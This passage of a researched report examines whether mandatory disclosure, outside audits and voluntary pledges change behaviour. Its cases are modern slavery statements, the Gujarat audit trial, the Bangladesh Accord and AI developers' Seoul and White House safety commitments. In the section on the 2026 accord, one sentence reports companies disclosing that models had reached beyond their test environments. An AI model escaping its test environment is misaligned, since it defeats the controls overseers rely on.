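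Investors don't seem to have expected the law to have much effect on the average company's value either. Cousins, Dutordoir and colleagues (2019) found no abnormal returns overall in the share prices of affected companies around eight events in the act's adoption, though some kinds of firm did better than others. This is weaker evidence about the effect on workers, because a cheap measure might help them a great deal without moving share prices.

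Australia's Modern Slavery Act of 2018 is a rough test of whether stricter content rules would help. Companies with revenue above A$100 million must cover set topics, and their statements go on a government register. The minister can name companies that don't comply, but there are no other substantive penalties, according to Mallesons' *Modern slavery proposed criminal offence for failure to prevent*. John McMillan, a law professor, led an official review of the act's first three years. According to Mondaq's *Modern Slavery Act reform*, the review found significant cultural change and broad support for the act, but no meaningful change for people living in modern slavery. So requiring set topics would probably not, by itself, have made the British law work much better.

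Neither country's review was designed to estimate what would have happened without the law. Slavery is also well hidden, so a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed. But after several years of reporting, neither government could identify clear benefits for the people the laws were meant to help, and both decided to go further.

After a consultation in 2019, the UK Government promised to require modern slavery statements to cover certain topics "when parliamentary time allows". Two parliamentary committees called for stronger rules in 2024 and 2025, but the government did not introduce a bill until 30 June 2026. The bill would prescribe the content of statements and make the people who sign them declare that they are accurate, according to Clifford Chance's *Proposed reforms to strengthen corporate reporting under the UK Modern Slavery Act* (2026). DLA Piper's *UK modern slavery reporting*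 (2026) reports that the maximum penalty would be £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher.

The bill hasn't yet become law. A parliamentary committee should report on it by 3 November 2026, according to Reed Smith's *What reforms to the Modern Slavery Act mean for organisations*. The firm expects enforcement to start with the 2027 reporting year and describes the new duty as a form of comply or explain. Companies would therefore face penalties mainly over their reports, and some campaigners want the law to go further. In April 2026 the charity Justice & Care called for a new law to replace section 54 with binding duties on businesses (*New report calls for stronger corporate accountability to tackle modern slavery*, 2026).

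In July 2026 the Australian government announced plans that come closer to this. They include civil penalties for failing to report properly, which McMillan had recommended, and a criminal offence, which goes beyond his recommendations. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia new modern slavery offence proposed* (2026), a company with revenue above A$100 million would commit the offence if it failed to prevent modern slavery in its supply chain, unless it could show that it had taken reasonable steps. The consultancy SAI Assurance says a bill is likely to follow in 2027.

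### California's supply chain law

California passed its Transparency in Supply Chains Act in 2010, and it took effect in January 2012. It covers retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide receipts of at least $100 million. They must publish what they do about slavery and human trafficking among their suppliers, under five headings: assessment, audit, certification, internal accountability and training. A firm that does nothing under any of these headings can comply by disclosing that.

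A 2022 study by Guoman She of the University of Hong Kong is the main attempt to measure the effects of such a law. HKU Business School's *Power to the Stakeholders* reports that firms covered by the act checked their suppliers more carefully and that the suppliers' human rights performance improved by 15%. Suppliers also broke labour laws less often. If Boston College's *Mandatory nonfinancial disclosure increases supply chain transparency* refers to the same study, the sample appears to have been about 1,500 firms observed between 2005 and 2016.

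The effects were stronger among firms that campaign groups were watching, firms with more socially minded investors, and firms whose suppliers operated in countries with a higher risk of abuse. This fits the theory of disclosure quite well, since firms with more to fear from exposure made bigger changes. The law also fixed the headings for firms' statements, which helps campaigners compare them.

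The study is much better evidence than a count of published statements. One reason for caution is that the period it covers includes the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed over 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The disaster put great pressure on Western clothing retailers, many of which the Californian law also covered. The firms that campaigners watched most closely would probably have responded most to Rana Plaza too.

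A firm's suppliers can also improve on average without any factory changing. Suppose a retailer buys from two factories that score 40 and 60 out of 100 for their treatment of workers. It drops the worse one and moves the orders to a third factory that scores 70. The average rises from 50 to 65, but conditions in all three factories are the same as before, and some workers at the first may have lost their jobs. Some firms in the study stopped buying from bad suppliers, and others took on good ones. Switching suppliers could still help workers in the long run if factories learn that they lose orders by treating people badly.

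Disclosure can also push firms towards worse suppliers. *Migration of Global Supply Chains*, a conference paper, examines laws in several countries that made firms report on environmental, social and governance matters. After these laws took effect, firms chose more new suppliers from countries with weaker enforcement and less public information about companies. The researchers suggest that firms were moving their problems to places where outsiders would find them harder to see. Those laws were broader than California's, which specifically covers suppliers, so this result and the California one could both be right.

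### When a published policy turns out to be false

Even if no law obliges a firm to follow the policy it publishes, people may be able to sue the firm if what it tells the public about its conduct is untrue. The best-known attempt is *Nike v. Kasky*.

In the 1990s, campaigners accused Nike of relying on sweatshops in Asia, and Nike publicly defended its labour practices. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued in 1998 under California's unfair competition law, claiming that Nike's statements were false and misled consumers. Nike replied that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected its statements because they were part of a public debate.

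California's lower courts sided with Nike, but the state's supreme court reversed their rulings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nike lawsuit (Kasky v Nike, re denial of labour abuses)*. That court held that the statements were commercial speech, a category that includes advertising and gets less constitutional protection. Nike appealed to the US Supreme Court, which agreed to hear the case but dismissed the appeal in June 2003 in a one-sentence order, according to Greenhouse (2003), in *Nike Free Speech Case Is Unexpectedly Returned to California*. The case then went back to California for trial.

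Nike settled that September for $1.5 million, so the case never went to trial. The Los Angeles Times' *Nike Settles Lawsuit Over Labor Claims* described the sum as minor for a company with $10.7 billion in annual revenue. Nike took in that much about every 75 minutes. The money went to the Fair Labor Association, in which companies, campaign groups and universities work together to promote labour standards.

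No court decided whether Nike's statements were false, and the US Supreme Court did not decide how far the First Amendment protects a company that describes its own labour practices. The Californian ruling stood, so companies doing business in the state could still face lawsuits over such statements. Kasky had sued on behalf of the general public, but in 2004 the state's voters limited private suits under the unfair competition law to people who had lost money or property because of the conduct.

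Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Nike settles controversial First Amendment case* (2003) reports that free-speech advocates feared companies would respond by saying less. Nike did so for a while, withholding its corporate responsibility report for 2002 from the public and blaming the Californian ruling. A policy disclosure law and the threat of a lawsuit might work better together than either does alone, because the law would make the firm publish something and the threat would discourage it from lying.

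Investors can sue too. American securities law already forbids companies to mislead their shareholders, and Newberg argued that Enron's failure to disclose Fastow's role might have been grounds for a claim even without section 406. Langevoort doubts that people hiding serious misconduct will disclose it because a rule tells them to. He thinks such rules are useful mainly because they give investors a federal remedy when the truth comes out.

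This kind of liability is much stronger for claims that a court can check. A court can look at payslips to test a company's claim that all its suppliers pay the minimum wage, but there is almost nothing to disprove in a claim that the company aspires to the highest standards.

### Whether firms respond by promising less

A company that may have to disclose each breach of its code, or defend the code in court, has a reason to write a weaker one. Manne (2007) makes the general argument in *The Hydraulic Theory of Disclosure Regulation and Other Costs of Disclosure*. A disclosure rule places a burden on some conduct, so firms look for the easiest way to avoid that burden. They might give up the conduct, as legislators hope, or switch to something they don't have to disclose.

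Under Section 406, companies can easily avoid announcing waivers by loosening their codes. Suppose a company's code bans all deals with its executives, and the board wants to rent the chief executive's plane. The board can grant a waiver and announce it publicly, or it can first rewrite the code to allow any deal that independent directors consider fair. After the rewrite, it can rent this plane and later ones without announcing a waiver. Manne predicted that companies would mostly rewrite their codes, so investors would learn less than before and executives might behave worse.

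Some lawyers saw the incentive. Rodrigues quotes a handbook for lawyers which advises that "the less frequently a company needs to grant waivers, the better", but also that companies shouldn't draft a code only with this in mind. Langevoort mentions one company whose code stated that an approval is not a waiver.

This is evidence of a motive, but there is much less evidence that companies acted on it. The 70 instances that Rodrigues and Stegemoller found show that many codes were permissive after the law. Manne himself conceded in Truth on the Market's *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers Under SOX* (2010) that they don't show the codes had been stricter before it. Newberg thought companies had changed their codes only modestly in response to section 406. Settling the matter would require comparing the wording of codes before and after the law, and ideally doing the same for a group of companies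 the law didn't cover. That would be difficult, because many companies had no reason to publish their codes until the law made them.

Defenders of policy disclosure can reply that it at least makes weak codes visible. Rodrigues and Stegemoller could find the permissive codes only because companies had to publish them. Section 406 also makes it harder to weaken a code in secret, since companies have to disclose amendments as well as waivers. Companies filed 56 amendments and 42 new codes with the SEC in the first half of 2007. However, a company whose code is weak from the start has no need to weaken it by amendment.

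Visibility helps only if somebody reads the documents and can act on them. Rodrigues describes the worry that investors can't tell one vague code from another, in which case a company gains nothing by writing a better one. The Californian results are more hopeful, because firms seem to have changed more where campaigners and investors were paying attention. In Britain that attention was harder to organise. For years the only public collection of slavery statements was the one the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre had built, and the registry the government later set up was voluntary for companies.

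## Whether disclosure needs outside checks and penalties

Outside checks can make reports more accurate, and firms that expect to be penalised for a bad report then improve. The best evidence is a randomised trial among factories in India. But few audits are run like those in the trial, and two studies of American chemical plants found no sign that outside certification made the plants cleaner or safer.

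Disclosure may need outside checks and penalties because the more customers punish bad results, the more a firm gains by publishing false ones.

Suppose a factory pollutes too much. Cleaning up would cost $200,000, and publishing the true pollution figure would cost $300,000 in lost orders. The factory would clean up if it had to report honestly, but if it can lie without penalty, it will publish a false figure instead. Now suppose an inspector checks one factory in five and fines any that lied $1.5 million. Lying then costs $300,000 on average, so cleaning up is the cheapest option. If the inspector checked half as often, or the fine were half as large, lying would cost $150,000 on average and the factory would lie again.

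### The trial in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly pollution audits for factories that could pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system with strict formal rules. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state regulator could strike off any auditor that filed a false report. A plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity. But auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have taken all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly looked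 at them.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
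- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, while the engineers found that 59% were. Auditors also reported a suspiciously large number of readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

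| Readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the new system, so the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors.

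About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. Almost all the difference came from water pollution and the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit was less than three percentage points higher, which could easily be chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in less than 10% of cases when its inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. A plant at 12 times the limit therefore had good reason to get down to four times, but much less reason to go further.

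The size of the fall is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank by nearly half, though they argue the extreme readings were genuine, citing those plants' bad records. They also couldn't test the four changes separately. But reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own.

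The auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator, so the trial tested checks and penalties rather than publicity. It shows that the dirtiest plants respond when a regulator that can cut off their electricity gets accurate figures. The plants might have responded much less if a campaign group had received the same figures.

### Firms that promise to police themselves

The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied factories covered by the Clean Air Act that had promised to police themselves in this way. The factories were more likely to keep the promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. Those with poor compliance records were much less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot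 replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

However, factories were also more likely to keep a promise made without an explicit threat of sanctions, which complicates the case for penalties. Firms may treat a promise made under threat as a way to get rid of the regulator. Regulators may also threaten the firms they trust least, which would probably have kept fewer promises anyway. The study can't fully separate these explanations because regulators didn't choose at random which firms to inspect or threaten.

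In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that factories that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then scrutinised them less. Both effects were clear among factories with clean records, but they found no evidence of either among those with bad records. So regulators seem to have reduced scrutiny at roughly the right factories, but self-policing did least at those that most needed to improve.

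### Responsible Care after certification

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, did not measurably reduce its members' pollution when they assessed themselves. The trade association later required outside certification, so the code offers a rare chance to compare self-assessment with outside auditing. According to Quality Digest, the code had little recognition or support from outsiders, some of whom were calling for independent oversight.

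Certification started in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Accredited auditing firms visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants. Companies had to renew the certificate every three years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), by Martina Vidovic, Michael Delgado and Neha Khanna, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no detectable effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest improvement. Still,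 both results held when the researchers accounted for the kind of firm that joins.

One likely reason is that the auditors checked management systems rather than results. As Vidovic and colleagues explained in an earlier draft, a company had to show that it had a process for setting environmental goals and assessing whether it met them. It didn't have to reach any particular emissions level, so an auditor could truthfully certify a plant that had well-documented processes but still polluted heavily.

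The code had also become less demanding relative to the law. Quality Digest reported that 87% of the code went beyond regulatory requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. Even perfect audits of the other 75% would mostly have confirmed that companies were obeying the law.

These results are also a reason for caution about ISO 14001, the environmental standard whose members seemed to break clean air rules less often. The chemical industry modelled its certification on ISO 14001, and both rely on audits of management systems. Such audits may help plants avoid violations without reducing their emissions, or the plants that chose ISO 14001 may already have been trying harder, in ways the earlier study couldn't fully correct for.

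### Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Barred windows and locked doors trapped many of them. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. A local subcontractor carried out the inspection for RINA.

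In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but arson doesn't explain why so many people were trapped. An auditor can't be expected to predict arson, but exits and window bars are among the easiest things in a factory to inspect.

RINA denied wrongdoing, and it is hard to know what the inspectors saw. The arrangement was weak even if they were honest, because RINA relied on another firm's visit, and a factory that expects inspectors can unlock its doors for the day. The certificate may have done harm by reassuring buyers who would otherwise have asked more questions. KiK, a German discount retailer that was the factory's main customer, agreed in 2016 to pay victims and their families more than $5 million.

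An audit can also fail because it leaves out an important risk. Before the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, auditors had checked at least two of the clothing factories inside it against a code used by European retailers. The code covered working conditions but not whether the building was structurally sound.

### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

After Rana Plaza, Western clothing companies set up two inspection programmes in Bangladesh. Most European companies that took part joined the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a legally binding agreement with two international trade unions. Walmart, Gap and other companies, mostly North American, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had no unions among its signatories.

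| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 200 companies, about 1,600 factories | Under 30 companies, about 700 factories |
| Who ran it | Companies and unions in equal numbers | A board set up by the companies |
| Paying for repairs | Companies had to make sure that factories could afford them | Companies helped factories to get loans |
| Inspections | By engineers, with published reports | By engineers, with published reports |
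| If a factory refused to make repairs | Members stopped buying from it | Members stopped buying from it |
| If a company broke its promises | Unions could take it to binding arbitration | Unions had no such right |

The unions took two companies to arbitration, claiming that neither had done enough to get its suppliers' factories repaired. Both settled, and in January 2018 one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. This is a far heavier penalty than delisting, and the people the code was meant to protect could pursue it through their unions.

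The repair figures don't show that the binding agreement worked better. The Accord reported that, by mid-2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in its first inspections. The Alliance reported 93% when it closed that December. But the dates differ, and each programme counted its own repairs.

Such percentages also depend on which factories a programme counts. If two factories have 100 hazards each, and one fixes 90 while the other fixes 10, the programme's repair rate is 50%. If the programme then suspends the second factory and stops counting it, the rate rises to 90% without any further repairs. The Alliance said it had suspended 178 factories. In 2016 four labour rights groups accused it of describing factories as on track when major repairs were overdue, though these groups were not neutral, since they had signed the Accord as witnesses.

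Hundreds of factories supplied members of both programmes, so if the Accord's engineers made a shared factory install fire doors, the Alliance could count those doors too. The Alliance's companies may also have tried harder because critics kept comparing them with the Accord. The figures therefore can't show how well a company-led programme would have done alone.

The similarities between the programmes may matter more than the differences. In both, engineers looked for physical defects, their findings were public, and a factory that refused to make repairs could lose many of its customers. Factories outside both programmes, which the Bangladeshi government was supposed to inspect, made much slower progress. These factories were often smaller and poorer and had no famous customers, so this comparison is also weak evidence about cause and effect.

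Laura Boudreau's randomised trial with the Alliance provides better evidence on one part of its work. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories did not comply properly. The Alliance enforced the requirement first at a randomly chosen group of the 84 factories in the trial. Those factories complied better and improved slightly on measures of safety, with no sign of harm to wages or employment. So a company-led programme can change practice when it enforces something specific and its members buy a large share of a factory's output.

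### The case against relying on audits

The best argument critics of audits have is that the audits firms usually get are very different from the reformed ones in Gujarat. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hired the auditor directly. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories in global supply chains. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and when the same individual had audited it before. Familiarity seems to make auditors more lenient or less observant, even though knowing a factory well might be expected to help them find more violations.

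Standard procedures can also stop people from using their judgement. During the Gujarat trial, the same researchers ran a second experiment that doubled government inspections at some plants and chose the timing of the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly better. Random checks worked well on the auditors, but the random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator chose, because its staff already had a good idea of where to look. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

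Cost is another problem, especially for voluntary codes. The reformed audits cost 45,000 rupees each, nearly twice the average of 24,000 that plants under the old system said they paid. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform brought benefits of about $7,300 per plant at a cost of $1,300, but most of the benefits went to people who breathed the air and used the water. In a voluntary programme, a plant that had to pay the extra cost might leave. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, around 30% of the plants in the study filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or said that the rule didn't apply to them, and especially dirty plants seem to have avoided reporting.

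Lenient auditors are hardest to catch in fields with no agreed test, where honest experts disagree. The engineers in Gujarat used the same methods as the auditors at the same outlets, so a large gap between their readings was a reason to suspect the auditor. By contrast, when Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social record, they found an average correlation of only 0.54 between the ratings. A bonus for accuracy could not work there, because nobody could say which agency was accurate. Audit rules for AI developers, such as Illinois's, raise the same problem.

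### When an audit is informative

An audit is informative if bad firms are much more likely to fail it than good ones. In a hypothetical group of 100 factories, 60 are safe, 40 are dangerous, and every safe factory passes.

| Dangerous factories that pass | Total passes | Chance that a factory with a pass is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 36 of 40 | 96 | 62.5% |
| 8 of 40 | 68 | 88% |

In the first row, a buyer who learns that a factory is certified can raise their estimate of its chance of being safe only from 60% to 62.5%, so the certificate is almost useless to them. If nearly everybody in a programme passes, the members may be excellent, or the auditors may be like the old ones in Gujarat. Outsiders can't tell which unless someone repeats a sample of the audits.

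Repeat checks seem to be the most useful feature for a programme to copy, and a few may be enough. In Gujarat, tentative evidence suggested that auditors became more accurate even at plants under the old system once the engineers had rechecked some of their work there. The auditors may have realised that they could be checked. But an auditor who depends on the factory for next year's work still has a reason to risk an inaccurate report, so repeat checks probably work best when someone other than the factory chooses and pays the auditor.

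The audit also has to measure what the code is supposed to change, and Responsible Care's audits didn't measure pollution. When a factory can stage compliance for a day, for example by unlocking a door, unannounced visits and private conversations with workers are likely to reveal more than a scheduled tour.

An accurate audit changes practice only where a bad result harms the company. The plants in Gujarat that were slightly over the limit also had more honest auditors, but they barely improved. To change what those plants did, the regulator would have had to punish smaller violations as well.

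## AI developers' safety pledges without a legal duty

Twelve AI developers published safety frameworks for severe risks from their models before any law required it. Eight of the twelve had no framework when they signed a pledge to publish one, so the pledge probably had some effect. But eight other signatories never published the kind of framework they had promised, and they seem to have faced no consequences. Many of the published frameworks leave the company free to decide how to respond once a danger appears.

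### Three sets of promises

AI developers have made three main sets of safety promises to governments.

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 2026 |
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| What was due | Eight promises, with no date for reporting | A published safety framework by February 2025 | Four layers of controls, with no reported deadline |
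| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody in particular | An outside auditor for each company |
| Penalty for a lapse | None | None | None |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, including IBM and NVIDIA, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, and let outsiders do the same (known as red-teaming)
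- share information about risks with governments and with each other
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark audio and images that their models generate
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do.

The companies agreed to start immediately and continue until regulations covered the same issues. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call the lack of monitoring a key design flaw. The wording was also loose. The July version covered only models more powerful than those already available, such as GPT-4, so a company whose models never surpassed GPT-4 had promised very little about them. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

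Britain and South Korea hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories, including Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. If it couldn't, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". It also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

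*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full from AGORA, does not assign anyone to check whether companies keep their commitments. Signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could keep that promise by explaining that no outsider does.

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the process. The companies also promised controls against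 models breaking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments because it includes an outside auditor. But it creates no legal duty, and Trump described it only as morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the accord will share the main weakness of Gujarat's old pollution audits. The companies signed it too recently to tell whether they will keep to it.

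### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They judged each of the 16 companies on evidence it had published itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

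The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The highest-scoring commitment, to mark AI-generated audio and images, makes the companies look better than they were. They averaged 92% on it, but half of them got full marks even though they made no models that produce audio or images. Without this commitment, the overall average would be about 47%.

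The protection of model weights had the lowest average, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the scores of individual companies fit the lower figure.) Some of those 11 hardly develop models, so the commitment didn't suit them. Others may have withheld details because describing security measures can help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three model-weight indicators, so a company can evidently disclose some information about its security.

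Companies were most willing to publish information that helps them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

All these scores measure only the public evidence of what companies did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish such evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero on security. The scoring could also be generous. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

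The scores also don't show that the pledge changed anything. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be another case of selection. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and had the six highest scores. Inflection, the seventh, scored 37%, below the September group's average. Signing early therefore seems to have mattered less than being a large developer that already did this kind of work.

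Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they did about each promise and whether they would have done it without the pledge.

### What happened at the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments set a deadline and required a public document, so anyone could see who had missed it. They are therefore a fair test of a deadline without a penalty.

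METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and keeps a public list of them. The table combines the count from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* with earlier and later counts.

| When the company published a framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Between the summit and the deadline, or soon after it | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (as a draft) |
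| Later, but by May 2025 | NVIDIA |
| Never, but published something related | IBM, Samsung |
| Not by the latest count | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that failed to publish, presumably because it includes these two.

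The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish. Only four had published a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counts 12 by May 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Magic already had frameworks when they signed, so the promise to publish one required little or nothing new from them. In its update for the Paris summit, OpenAI pointed to the framework it had published after an earlier summit, in 2023. Of the 16 companies that had no framework when they signed, half later published one.

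Those eight can't be attributed to the pledge alone, because companies that sell in Europe had another reason to write a framework. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI already contained a similar requirement.

A few signatories joined so late that the pledge can hardly have guided their work. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit deadline, the UK government added NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI to the list (MLex, 2025). Magic already had a framework, and NVIDIA published one within about three months. MiniMax and 01.AI gained a place on a prominent list of responsible companies but published no framework.

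None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework, and neither did Alibaba or DeepSeek, which never signed. Signing therefore made no visible difference among Chinese developers, though five companies are too few to prove much.

Some of the companies that published nothing have a partial excuse. The commitments apply to "frontier" models, which match or exceed the most advanced ones available. A small developer might say that it had none, although it could have explained that in a page or two.

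The Midas Project (2025), a campaigning watchdog, was harsher than METR because it graded the documents' contents. A few days after the summit, it reported that ten of the original 16 signatories had not fully met the commitment, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

The governments that announced the pledge don't appear to have penalised any signatory. The latest update recorded on the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added the four late signatories and removed none.

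### What the frameworks commit companies to

Most frameworks use an "if-then" rule. OpenAI's has a "High" threshold for models that could help somebody with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It also requires safeguards during development for models above the more serious "Critical" threshold. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk.

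METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all 12 frameworks. Every framework describes some safeguards for releasing models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. The 20 Seoul signatories promised both, but only seven have a framework that includes both. Cohere's framework has neither. It concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious but mostly not the catastrophic risks that other companies address.

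Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than vague ones such as "we may consider".

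The median score was 18%. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%. The three companies that had frameworks before the Seoul pledge averaged 29%, while the eight that had none when they signed it averaged 16%. One explanation is that companies that had been less keen to write a framework wrote thinner ones after pledging to. The older frameworks had also been revised more.

The best results were for go/no-go decisions. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they would decide whether to develop or release a model. They did much worse on anything that would let outsiders predict or check the decision:

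- No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity.
- Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.
- All 12 scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The scores are low partly because the standard is very high. Airlines and nuclear operators have had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues describe their own criteria as aspirational. The researchers all worked at SaferAI during the study, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They disclosed this and published the reasons for every score.

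A framework can also score well without being good. Meta came fourth, with 21%, partly because it spells out threat scenarios in detail. But the Future of Life Institute judged in its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) that Meta had set the trigger for taking precautions too high. Stelling and colleagues warn that they checked whether a company had made a commitment, not its quality or whether the company kept it.

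xAI promised in its framework to share the results of safety tests, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results. On tests of hacking ability, Grok 4 exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published in August. That version contains other numerical thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found that xAI doesn't specify what it will do when a model crosses one.

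The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, but Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened commitments without a clear justification. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A pause is probably the most expensive commitment in a framework, so one would expect it to be the first voluntary promise that companies weaken or drop.

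### Whether voluntary disclosure lasts

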